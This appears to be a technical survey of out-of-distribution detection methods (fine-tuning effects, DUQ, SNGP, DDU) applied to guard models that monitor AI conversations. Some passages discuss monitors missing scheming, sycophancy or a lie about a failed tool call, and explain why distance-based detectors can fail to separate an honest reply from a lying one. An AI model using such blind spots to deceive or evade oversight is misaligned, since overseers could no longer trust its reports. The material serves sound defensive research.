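In Chen and colleagues' table, every test of a new style uses a classifier with two labels, and every test of new classes uses one with at least four. Some of the damage from fine-tuning could therefore come from having so few labels, since telling two classes apart takes few features. The 20 Newsgroups results help separate the effect of the number of labels from the effect of the kind of novelty. Fine-tuning on 20 topics still hurt detection of new domains, but the miss rates of 9% to 29% were much lower than the 61.8% that Uppaal and colleagues found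 for a two-label classifier of movie reviews. The kind of novelty seems to determine whether fine-tuning helps or hurts, and the number of labels may affect how much.

Having few labels doesn't always prevent the benefit, either. Podolskiy and colleagues merged ROSTD's 12 intents into three, and the miss rate was 0.7%. But ROSTD is fairly easy, because many of its unfamiliar requests are emotional or vague and so differ in style as well as intent. None of these studies tested a two-label classifier on a new class in familiar-looking text, which is the combination closest to a guard model.

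The near-perfect scores for pretrained models also deserve some caution because many of the datasets differ greatly in text length. Chen and colleagues report that the short movie reviews average 19 tokens and the long ones 230, so a program that counted words would also do well. The 20 Newsgroups posts average 289 tokens, while most of the datasets compared with them average fewer than 50. The pretrained model detected all of these datasets perfectly except the long movie reviews, which are closest in length to the newsgroup posts. Even there it missed only 1.2%, so it wasn't relying on length alone. But between tweets and Wikipedia comments, which differ less in length, it missed 44% in one direction and 74% in the other.

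### Evidence that fine-tuning damages features

Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in detection to the distortion of "task-agnostic features", general properties of language that the labels don't require. To test this, they saved copies of RoBERTa as it was being fine-tuned on short movie reviews. For each copy, they trained small classifiers to predict two such properties from its representations: sentence length and whether two adjacent words had been swapped. Accuracy on both fell as fine-tuning went on, and so did detection of the long reviews.

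This measurement, of a kind the MOOD benchmark lacks, supports the claim that narrow training degrades features, but it is still a correlation because many things change during fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues therefore tried three training methods meant to protect pretrained features. The best method trained the output layer first and then the whole network. It lowered the average miss rate on new styles from 81.0% to 60.3%, still about twice the pretrained model's 29.9%, and raised the miss rate on new classes from 33.9% to 41.6%. We would expect this result if damaged features were the cause and the methods only partly prevented the damage.

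How well a fine-tuned classifier recognizes unfamiliar text also depends on the training objective. Adding a contrastive penalty with a margin, which keeps texts with different labels at least a set distance apart, cut misses on the long reviews from 91.3% to 32.6%. A similar penalty without the margin cut them only to 88.1%. Both classifiers were about as accurate as the ordinary one on the reviews they were trained to classify, so a developer could not have used that accuracy to tell which of them could still recognize unfamiliar text.

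Part of the pretrained model's weakness on new classes comes from how its representations were extracted. Chen and colleagues had used the representation of a single special token. When they averaged over all tokens in the first and last layers instead, the pretrained model's miss rate on new classes fell from 70.7% to 47.5%, closing more than half of the gap to the fine-tuned model, but its miss rate on new styles rose from 29.9% to 36.0%. They also averaged the normalized distances from the pretrained and fine-tuned models. This combined score missed about 37% of new styles and 36% of new classes, slightly more than the better model in each case but far fewer than the worse one.

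### Larger language models

Most guard models are built on decoder models, which predict text from left to right and are much larger than RoBERTa. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, repeated the comparison on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the smallest with LoRA to write out the name of the correct class. The miss rates for Mahalanobis distance were:

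| Familiar text | Novelty | 7B, pretrained | 65B, pretrained | 7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short movie reviews | New domains | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | New domains | 0.0% | 0.5% or less | 0.3% |
| Banking requests | New classes | 56.8% | 25.5% | 23.1% |
| Travel requests | New classes | 68.0% | 18.2% | 4.5% |

Fine-tuning again helped with new classes, but this time it did almost no harm on new domains. Larger models also did better, and on banking requests the largest pretrained model did nearly as well as the smallest fine-tuned one. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) reports similarly strong results on new domains without using distances.

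 The 2024 paper scores a text by the ratio of the probabilities that the fine-tuned and pretrained models assign to it.

Liu and colleagues left out the long movie reviews when short ones were the familiar data, because both are sentiment datasets. Fine-tuning had harmed RoBERTa's detection most on that pair, so their results don't establish that a larger model would keep the difference between the two.

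The form of fine-tuning also mattered. When Liu and colleagues replaced LLaMA's usual output layer with a new classifier layer, the model got worse at detecting new domains during training, as RoBERTa had. A new layer starts with random weights, and its early errors may disturb the features learned by the layers below it. That would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that training the output layer first reduces the damage. MOOD's guard models also have a new classifier layer, so the more reassuring numbers in the table may not apply to them.

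### Distinct representations are not enough

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder model is almost surely injective, meaning that it gives any two different prompts different last-token representations. This seems at first to rule out feature collapse in decoder models.

The proof considers the squared distance between the representations of two prompts $s$ and $s'$, as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

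$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

The components of a typical language model are smooth enough to make $h$ a real-analytic function, meaning that it equals its power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which random weights have zero probability of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, so $h$ is not zero everywhere. They then show that a finite number of gradient descent steps can't map a continuous range of starting weights into that set.

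Their experiments agree with the theorem. They compared every pair of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs for each model, and found no two prompts with the same representation. The theorem assumes random starting weights and ordinary gradient descent, so it doesn't directly cover a guard model fine-tuned with LoRA, but there is no obvious reason to expect identical representations there.

This makes complete erasure an unlikely explanation for a missed failure in decoder models, because if every prompt has its own representation, every property of the prompt is in principle recoverable from it. But the feature can still be weakened or ignored. Injectivity only requires different prompts to have different representations, however close together, while a detector needs the new input to be farther from the training data than familiar inputs usually are. A good hash function, for example,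 turns files into short codes and almost never gives two files the same code, but the distance between two codes doesn't indicate how similar the files are.

A nearest-neighbor score shows the problem in numbers. Suppose an honest reply has the representation $z$ and a lying one has $z + \delta$. If $d_k$ is the straight-line distance to the $k$-th closest training example, the triangle inequality gives

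$$|d_k(z+\delta) - d_k(z)| \le \|\delta\|$$

In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two of the 100,000 prompts were 0.62 apart. If the honest and lying replies were that close, their scores could differ by at most 0.62. If the scores of familiar conversations varied by, say, 5 units, the detector would almost certainly miss the lie. Mahalanobis distance could still detect it, but only if familiar conversations varied very little in the direction of $\delta$.

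Some distinct inputs end up with extremely similar representations. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, compare a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. They prove that, if information about position fades with distance, the two last-token representations become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the representations of two strings of ones was near the limit of numerical precision at around 50 digits. More varied digits delayed the effect.

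This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, since a distance can be positive at every length and still shrink toward zero. A computer with limited numerical precision may then round the two representations to the same values. Ordinary text seems much less vulnerable. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance between prompts grew at first and then leveled off as the prompts got longer.

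Larger gaps between prompts don't guarantee better detection either. Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of three models at 8-bit precision, and the smallest gap between prompts increased in all three. When Liu and colleagues did the same to LLaMA-7B, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on new domains fell from 99.1% to 95.5%. The models and texts differ, but the comparison suggests the smallest gap is a poor predictor of how well a detector will work.

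*How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2026) addresses detection itself. It proves that, under a condition on the training loss, transformers (the type of network behind all these language models) can learn to separate familiar data from unfamiliar data, when the two don't overlap, if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Prompts of limited length meet this finiteness requirement. Like injectivity, though, the result concerns what a transformer can do in principle, and a guard model trained only on safe and unsafe labels may never learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar data.

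### Which kind of novelty is new misbehavior?

An unseen kind of misbehavior often resembles a new class in a familiar domain. MOOD's scheming, sycophancy and controlling sets are the clearest cases, because Feng and colleagues drew the prompts for these sets from the same distribution as the training data and changed only the assistant's replies. The other four sets also have unusual prompts, such as coded requests or tool calls, so they partly resemble new domains. But for a monitor trained on many honest tool calls, a lie about a failed call would be a new class in a familiar domain.

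The comparison with new classes is imperfect because a guard model has only two labels, and a new kind of misbehavior belongs under the existing label "unsafe". In that respect, new misbehavior resembles the new styles that Chen and colleagues tested, where the labels stay the same and fine-tuning does harm.

If unseen misbehavior mostly acts like a new class, that could explain why a fine-tuned guard's activations worked better in MOOD than the pretrained model's. The guard's advantage on scheming fits this explanation. But its advantage was even larger on jailbreaks, which have unusual prompts, and based on the RoBERTa results, the pretrained model should have done better on those. The guard's activations also made harmless Swahili conversations stand out, even though a new language is a clear change of domain. The kind of novelty therefore probably explains only part of MOOD's result.

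## Two ways to make a network preserve distances: DUQ and SNGP

If training maps a new failure to the same place as familiar inputs, no distance score can separate them. Two methods from 2020 try to prevent this. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) adds a penalty to the training loss. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) limits how much each layer can stretch its input and replaces the output layer with one that takes distance into account. Both came from work on image classifiers.

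### The bi-Lipschitz condition

A network $h$ satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition if there are positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ such that, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$L_1\, d(x,x') \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\, d(x,x')$$

Here $d$ is some measure of distance between inputs. The lower bound keeps the representations of different inputs apart. If $L_1$ is 0.5, inputs 10 units apart have representations at least 5 units apart. The upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the representation. If $L_2$ is 2, noise that moves an input by 0.1 moves its representation by at most 0.2, so the noise is unlikely to set off a false alarm.

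The upper bound does not prevent feature collapse. A network that gives every input the same representation satisfies the bound for any $L_2$, because the distance between any two representations is zero.

A drawback of the lower bound is that it forces the network to represent things that may not matter. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which introduced DUQ, illustrates this with two input features, much like those in the linear model of feature collapse. Only the first feature is related to the label, and the second is a thousand standard deviations from its mean for some new input. A doctor would want to know about this if the features were medical measurements, but the classifier would be right to ignore it if the second feature were the temperature on a distant planet.

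The training data could be identical in the two cases, so the data can't be used to determine which response is right. A developer who knows that some change never matters can build that into the network, as designers of convolutional networks do for shifts in an object's position. Otherwise, a network that preserves distances will raise some false alarms about distant planets.

### DUQ's centroids and scores

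An ordinary classifier's softmax output has to divide 100% among the known classes, so it can't directly report that none of them fits. DUQ drops the softmax and gives each class $c$ a centroid $e_c$, a point that represents the class. The network computes features $f(x)$, a separate matrix $W_c$ transforms them for each class, and the score for class $c$ is

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|W_c f(x) - e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

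where $n$ is the number of coordinates in the centroid. The score is 1 at the centroid and falls toward 0 with distance, at a rate set by the length scale $\sigma$. In the image experiments $\sigma$ was 0.1. With that value, features that differ from the centroid by 0.01 per coordinate (as a root mean square) score 0.995, a difference of 0.1 scores 0.61, and a difference of 0.3 scores 0.01. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score. If even the highest score is low, it treats the input as unfamiliar.

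The training loss handles each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$-\sum_c \left[\, y_c \log K_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-K_c) \,\right]$$

The label $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so training pulls an image's features toward the correct centroid and pushes them away from the rest. Each centroid is updated as a running average of its class's features, not by gradient descent. A new batch typically contributes between 0.1% and 1% of that average.

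Networks of this type date from the 1990s, and researchers abandoned them partly because the centroids were unstable. The slow average largely fixed this instability, but DUQ also needs a penalty on large weights to stop the centroids from drifting farther apart. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, DUQ and an ordinary softmax network both reached 92.4% accuracy.

### The two-sided gradient penalty

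Nothing described so far prevents feature collapse. If anything the loss encourages it, because the ideal outcome is for every image in a class to land on one point. DUQ therefore adds a penalty on the gradient of the summed scores with respect to the input:

$$\lambda\left(\Big\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\Big\|^2 - 1\right)^2$$

The length of this gradient measures how quickly the sum changes when the input changes. The penalty is zero when the length is 1 and grows as the length rises above or falls below 1, which is why van Amersfoort and colleagues call it two-sided. A one-sided penalty would apply only to lengths above 1, so a network that ignored its input would have a penalty of zero.

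At the centroid, the score peaks and its gradient is zero, so an image that lands exactly there incurs the full penalty $\lambda$. At a difference of 0.01 per coordinate from the centroid, the score is still 0.995, but it changes by about 1 for each unit of change in that difference. If the difference changes one for one with the input, the penalty nearly vanishes, and the classification loss barely increases.

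The penalty still doesn't enforce the lower bound. The sum of the scores is a single number, so its gradient has only one direction at each input. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, and the penalty has no effect in the 3,071 directions perpendicular to the gradient. In the example with two features, the sum could change at a rate of 1 with the first feature and not at all with the second. The penalty would then be zero even if the second feature had collapsed completely.

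Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge the problem, calling their explanation of the penalty "speculative" and saying that collapse still seems mathematically possible. The case for the penalty is therefore mostly experimental. Penalizing the gradient of the features would be more natural, but calculating it exactly takes a lot of compute, and a random estimate that takes less gave poor results on larger datasets.

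### DUQ's experiments

The first test used "two moons", a set of 1,000 points that form two interlocking crescents, one per class. With the two-sided penalty, DUQ was confident on the crescents and uncertain everywhere else, including the gap between them. With the one-sided penalty or none, it was also confident in regions far from the data. An ensemble of softmax networks was uncertain only along a diagonal line between the crescents, because its members had all learned nearly the same boundary. It was confident everywhere else, even far from the data.

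Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested whether a network trained on images of clothing could flag handwritten digits as unfamiliar, and whether one trained on CIFAR-10 could do the same for photographs of house numbers. The table gives the AUROC scores.

| Method | Clothing against digits | CIFAR-10 against house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 84.3% | 90.6% |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 86.1% | 93.3% |
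| DUQ without the penalty | 94.8% | 86.1% |
| DUQ with the penalty | 95.5% | 92.7% |

The penalty helped much more on CIFAR-10 than on clothing. On clothing, the centroids account for nearly all of DUQ's advantage over softmax. The best penalty weight raised AUROC by only 0.7 points, about as much as results varied between runs, and the largest weights lowered it to around 93%. On CIFAR-10, DUQ without the penalty did worse than softmax. Adding the penalty raised AUROC by 6.6 points, which put DUQ 2.1 points ahead of softmax and slightly behind the ensemble. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%.

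Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the penalty matters more on CIFAR-10 because images within a class vary more, which makes the network more likely to collapse different images onto one centroid. If they are right, a guard model built this way would depend heavily on the penalty, because its "safe" class would have to cover text as varied as recipes, tax questions and poetry.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose. Tuning it for accuracy doesn't work, since accuracy tends to fall as $\lambda$ rises. For the clothing network, van Amersfoort and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ on a third dataset rather than on the digits. For CIFAR-10, they chose the value whose uncertainty scores best separated the network's correct predictions from its mistakes on held-out familiar images. They prefer the second method because it needs no unfamiliar examples.

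### Training time and stability

On one graphics card, a pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 21 seconds for a softmax network, 27 for DUQ without the penalty, and 103 for DUQ with it. An ensemble of five softmax networks took 105 seconds. The penalty slows training because every step has to differentiate through another gradient. It isn't computed when the trained network makes predictions, and DUQ is then only about 25% slower than a single softmax network.

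DUQ had more serious trouble on larger tasks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a ResNet-50 failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and suggests that the gradient penalty was the cause. Replacing the penalty with spectral normalization made it possible to train the whole network, but training still needed careful tuning. Even then, DUQ's results varied more than those of DDU, a method from Mukhoti and colleagues that combines spectral normalization with a simpler score. On house numbers, DUQ's detection score was 88.7% ± 6.3, compared with 89.6% ± 1.6 for DDU.

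Residual networks such as ResNet-50 may be especially prone to this. Each block adds a learned correction $g(x)$ to its input and outputs $x + g(x)$. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* that the easiest way to give such a block a slope of exactly 1 is to push $g$ toward zero, which leaves the block's input almost unchanged.

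*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) repairs DUQ by replacing its penalty with a feature extractor whose bi-Lipschitz bounds are explicit parameters, which builds the condition into the network's design. The original version is still in use. The uncertainty library *probly* (2026) includes DUQ with a penalty weight of 0.5 and a length scale of 0.1, the same values as in the 2020 experiment on CIFAR-10.

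### The reasoning behind SNGP

Liu, Lin and colleagues, who introduced SNGP, are a different team from the one that compared LLaMA models. They begin with a worst-case argument. On familiar inputs, it makes sense to trust what the classifier has learned. On unfamiliar ones the true label could be anything, and the prediction with the smallest worst-case error gives every class the same probability. If $q(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is familiar and there are $C$ classes, the best prediction is

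$$p(y\mid x) = q(x)\, p_{\text{learned}}(y\mid x) + (1-q(x))\,\frac{1}{C}$$

A guard model with two labels would therefore give a completely unfamiliar conversation a 50% probability of being "unsafe". Whether that raises an alarm depends on the threshold.

An ordinary classifier has no good estimate of $q(x)$. Its confidence depends on how far an input's representation lies from the boundary between classes, so an input far from all the training data can get a very confident prediction if its representation is also far from the boundary. To fix this, SNGP has to make the hidden layers preserve distances between inputs and make the output layer respond to distance from the training data.

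### Spectral normalization by power iteration

The spectral norm of a weight matrix $W$ is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Computing it exactly at every training step would be slow, so SNGP estimates it by power iteration. Starting from a random vector $u$, the method repeats

$$v \leftarrow \frac{W^\top u}{\|W^\top u\|}, \qquad u \leftarrow \frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|}, \qquad \hat\lambda = u^\top W v$$

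Each round turns $u$ and $v$ toward the direction that $W$ stretches most. For example, suppose $W$ stretches one axis by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, and $u$ starts halfway between the axes. The estimate $\hat\lambda$ is 2.86 after one round and 2.998 after two. One round per training step is enough in practice, because the weights change little between steps and each round can start from the previous vectors.

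If $\hat\lambda$ exceeds a chosen limit $c$, training multiplies the whole matrix by $c/\hat\lambda$. With $c = 0.95$, the stretching factors in the example fall from 3 and 1 to about 0.95 and 0.32.

On its own, this would make feature collapse worse, since it shrinks the weaker direction too. It can help only in a network with residual connections, where the original input passes through each block alongside the shrunken branch.

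### Deriving the bound

Let a residual block compute $h(x) = x + g(x)$, and suppose its branch $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $a$, with $a$ below 1. Because $x = h(x) - g(x)$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| + \|g(x)-g(x')\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| + a\,\|x-x'\|$$

Moving the last term to the left gives the lower bound. The upper bound follows from adding the most that $g$ can contribute:

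$$(1-a)\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+a)\,\|x-x'\|$$

The branch can cancel part of the difference between two inputs but never all of it. Each further block multiplies the bounds by the same factors, so $L$ blocks keep distances between $(1-a)^L$ and $(1+a)^L$ times the original. For ten blocks, the guarantee looks like this:

| Largest stretch by each branch, $a$ | Smallest possible ratio of new to old distance | Largest possible ratio |
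|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.95 | 0.0000000000001 | 795 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 |

At $a = 0.5$ the network may shrink one difference a thousandfold and stretch another 58-fold. Like injectivity, that rules out exact collapse but hardly guarantees a usable distance. At $a = 1$ the lower bound vanishes, because the branch could compute $g(x) = -x$ and send every input to zero. (The theorem as published allows $a = 1$, but its own formula then gives a lower bound of zero.)

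These are worst cases. A network would reach the lower limit only if every block shrank the same difference as much as it could, and a trained network may stay well above that limit.

### Practical settings break the theorem

For ordinary dense layers, Liu, Lin and colleagues recommend a limit $c$ between 0.95 and 1. At those values the lower bound holds but is extremely weak. For convolutional layers, limits that tight hurt accuracy, and the image experiments use $c = 6$. A branch with that limit can easily cancel its input, so the lower bound no longer applies.

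The upper bound also becomes meaningless. The network in those experiments, a 28-layer Wide ResNet, has 12 residual blocks, each with two convolutional layers in its branch. If each layer stretched distances by a factor of 6, a branch could stretch them by a factor of 36, and the upper bound for the whole network would be $37^{12}$, or about 7 billion billion.

The real stretching factors may be quite different from $c$, because the usual way of applying spectral normalization to a convolution doesn't control its true spectral norm precisely, and other components, such as batch normalization, rescale the layers again. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that the loose limit raises the question of whether some other mechanism is at work. They advise searching for the smallest $c$ that keeps the original accuracy. This is sensible, but it means that accuracy determines the setting,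 whether or not the bound holds.

In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, an extended version of the first paper, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) give two more reasons not to take the theorem literally. First, the theorem assumes that the representation has as many dimensions as the input, but the Wide ResNet reduces 3,072 numbers to 640, so it can't preserve every distance. It could in principle still preserve distances among images that vary in fewer ways. Second, a very tight limit would make each block do almost nothing, so the network would learn little. They therefore aim to preserve distances only approximately, and use $c$ to balance sensitivity against the freedom to learn.

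### A Gaussian process as the output layer

A Gaussian process is a statistical model in which nearby inputs have similar outputs and uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. SNGP applies one to the representations, measuring the similarity of two of them by

$$k(h,h') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|h-h'\|^2\right)$$

An exact Gaussian process needs a matrix with one row and one column per training example, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of their number. SNGP avoids this with random features:

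$$\Phi(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos\left(-W_R\,h(x) + b\right)$$

SNGP draws the entries of $W_R$ and $b$ at random and then keeps them fixed. The inner product of two feature vectors, $\Phi(x)^\top\Phi(x')$, approximates $k(x, x')$, and $D = 1{,}024$ features were enough in the image experiments. The output for each class is $\Phi(x)^\top\beta$, where $\beta$ is a vector of weights that the network learns along with its other layers.

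In the last pass through the training data, SNGP also adds up a matrix that records which feature directions the data cover. In the two-class case,

$$\hat\Sigma^{-1} = I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top, \qquad \mathrm{var}(x) = \Phi(x)^\top\,\hat\Sigma\,\Phi(x)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network predicts for training example $i$. Suppose 1,000 training examples have the same feature vector, of length 1, and the network gives each a probability of 0.9. An input that matches them has a variance of $1/(1 + 1000 \times 0.09)$, or about 0.011. An input whose feature vector is perpendicular to theirs has a variance of 1.

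Because of the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance depends on the network's confidence as well as on distance. If the network is 99.9% sure of each of the 1,000 examples, the matching input's variance rises to about 0.5, half that of the completely unfamiliar input. A classifier trained until it is nearly certain about everything could therefore lose much of this signal.

Finally, SNGP uses the variance to make its prediction less confident. The 2022 version divides the outputs by $\sqrt{1 + (\pi/8)\,\mathrm{var}(x)}$ before converting them to probabilities. This has a modest effect on its own, since a variance of 1 lowers a prediction of 98.2% only to 96.7%. The output should also shrink toward zero far from the training data, because the similarities $k$ do. Random features only approximate this shrinkage, and in a one-dimensional test the approximation added small periodic ripples.

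### What each part of SNGP contributes

Both parts of SNGP seemed necessary on two moons and a similar two-dimensional problem. SNGP's uncertainty rose with distance from the training data, much like that of an exact Gaussian process. A 12-layer network with the new output layer but no spectral normalization was still confident about a cluster of unfamiliar points, presumably because its hidden layers had discarded what distinguished those points from the training data.

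For images, the two SNGP papers report conflicting results. Both use a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and test it on house numbers and on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 is the harder test because its photographs look much like the training images but show other classes. The 2020 paper reports AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the 2022 paper reports AUROC.

| Network | House numbers, 2020 AUPR | CIFAR-100, 2020 AUPR | House numbers, 2022 AUROC | CIFAR-100, 2022 AUROC |
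|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.1% | 83.5% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| Spectral normalization only | 97.4% | 85.9% | 94.5% | 89.4% |
| Gaussian process only | 97.6% | 88.7% | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| Both (SNGP) | 99.0% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 90.2% |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 96.4% | 88.8% | 94.7% | 91.4% |

In the 2020 results, spectral normalization and the Gaussian process layer each help, and combining them works best. In the 2022 results, the Gaussian process layer accounts for the entire gain. Spectral normalization makes no difference to an ordinary network and doesn't improve one that already has the layer. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, SNGP scores higher on house numbers than the Gaussian process alone, at 84.6% against 83.5%, but results varied by about 2 points between runs.

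Part of the conflict may come from how the papers scored unfamiliarity. The 2020 paper used the Dempster-Shafer score,

$$u(x) = \frac{C}{C + \sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{g_k(x)}}$$

where $g_k$ is the raw output for class $k$. This score treats large outputs as a sign of familiarity. In an ordinary classifier, however, adding the same constant to all the outputs changes no probability and leaves the classification loss the same, yet it changes $u$. The score therefore depends on something that ordinary training barely controls, which may be why the ordinary network looks so bad in the first column. Its 78.1% is close to what guessing would give, about 72%, if house numbers are the positive cases and the test used all 26,000 of them with 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

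The 2022 table uses the probability of the top class as its score, which is fairer to an ordinary network. The same paper finds that the Dempster-Shafer score generally detects unfamiliar images better, with an AUROC of 98.4% on house numbers. Spectral normalization might matter more under that score. But the papers differ in their metric and training setup too, so the score may not fully explain the different results.

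With a limit of 6 on each layer, the theorem provided no lower bound in these networks, so its proof gave no reason to expect spectral normalization to help. This makes the 2022 results less surprising. They are evidence for using an output layer that responds to distance, but only weak evidence about a network that preserves distances.

A test on bacterial DNA gives spectral normalization somewhat more support. It also matches the problem of unseen misbehavior more closely, because the unfamiliar sequences are new classes in a familiar kind of data and weren't chosen for looking strange. In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to recognize ten classes of bacteria and tested it on 60 classes that biologists discovered later. AUROC for detecting the new classes was 64.0% for an ordinary network, 65.8% with spectral normalization, 65.4% with the Gaussian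 process layer and 67.2% with both. Each part helped, but even the full method was much closer to guessing (50%) than to reliable detection.

SNGP is much easier to scale than DUQ, which Liu and colleagues left out of their ImageNet comparison because they found it hard to scale without losing accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, SNGP reached 76.1% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. It also reduced calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, from 3.2% to 1.3%. Most of that improvement again came from the Gaussian process layer, since using that layer alone reduced the error to 1.7%.

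SNGP adds a moderate amount of running time. In the 2020 experiments, it took 6.25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 3.91 for an ordinary network and 38.10 for the ensemble of ten. On CIFAR-100, it took 6.94 milliseconds, compared with 5.20 for the ordinary network. The extra work in the output layer depends on the number of random features, not the size of the network, so it should be a smaller share of the total in a large model.

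### Pixel distance and meaning

Even a perfect bi-Lipschitz network preserves only the distance $d$ in the condition. For images, spectral normalization works with straight-line distance between pixel values, which can be a poor guide to meaning. In a 32-by-32 black-and-white image of alternating one-pixel-wide vertical stripes, shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel changes all 1,024 pixels and moves the image by 32 units, though a person would hardly notice. Filling in nine pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, but it moves the image by only 3 units.

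The 2020 paper argues that the bi-Lipschitz condition usually leads a network to preserve meaningful distances anyway. In this argument, the upper bound makes the network insensitive to meaningless noise, and the lower bound keeps it sensitive to real differences. But each bound uses the same constant in every direction, so the condition doesn't distinguish noise from real differences.

The 2022 paper examines the problem more carefully. Suppose the difference in meaning between two inputs, $d_X$, is $r$ times their surface distance $d_S$. The lower bound on surface distance then implies

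$$\|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\ge\; L_1\, d_S(x,x') = \frac{L_1}{r}\, d_X(x,x')$$

Some guarantee remains, but it is weakest where $r$ is large, that is, where a small edit greatly changes the meaning. Liu and colleagues give the example of adding "not" to a sentence. They note that data augmentation and pretraining can do better here, because both give the network information about which changes matter. Spectral normalization works without this information, but it treats all directions alike.

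For a monitor that reads conversations, a tight bound could even make detection harder. Suppose two replies about a failed tool call, one honest and one lying, differ in a few words and are 1 unit apart on the surface, while two harmless conversations on different topics are 40 units apart. In a network of ten blocks with $a = 0.1$, the tightest setting in the table of bounds, the representations of the two replies can be at most 2.6 units apart, and those of the harmless conversations must be at least 14 apart. The network could not discard the difference in topic or enlarge much the difference between honesty and lying. A nearest-neighbor detector that tolerated ordinary changes of topic would then almost certainly miss the lie.

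## Tests of whether distance preservation is what helps

SNGP changes both the hidden layers and the output layer, and the two SNGP papers differ on which change helps detect unfamiliar images. Mukhoti and colleagues separated the two changes in DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), released in 2021 and published in 2023. DDU keeps the residual connections and spectral normalization but uses an ordinary softmax output layer. If DDU detects unfamiliar images as well as DUQ and SNGP do, the special output layers of DUQ and SNGP aren't needed. Removing spectral normalization from DDU then tests whether distance preservation is needed.

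### Gaussians fitted after training

When training is over, DDU runs the training set through the network once more and computes the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the representations in each class $c$. A new input with representation $z$ gets the density

$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$. A low density marks the input as unfamiliar. This is close to a Mahalanobis detector, because the logarithm of each Gaussian is

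$$\log \mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c) = -\tfrac{1}{2} D_c^2(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma_c + \text{constant}$$

where $D_c$ is the Mahalanobis distance to class $c$. The main difference is that each class has its own covariance matrix, while the usual detector uses one for all classes. Mukhoti and colleagues found that separate matrices worked better on every test except house numbers.

DDU uses the softmax output to measure ambiguity rather than unfamiliarity. A scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is ambiguous but familiar, and a conversation on the border between safe and unsafe may be too. DUQ tends to confuse ambiguity with unfamiliarity because an ambiguous input falls between two centroids, far from both. In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) tested how well several methods distinguish ambiguous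 digits from unfamiliar images. DDU reached an AUROC of almost 100%, compared with 74% for SNGP.

### DDU against DUQ and SNGP

The main comparison used a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and AUROC for three sets of unfamiliar images, averaged over 25 runs. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
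|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 96.0% | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| DDU | 96.0% | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Ensemble of five | 96.6% | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |

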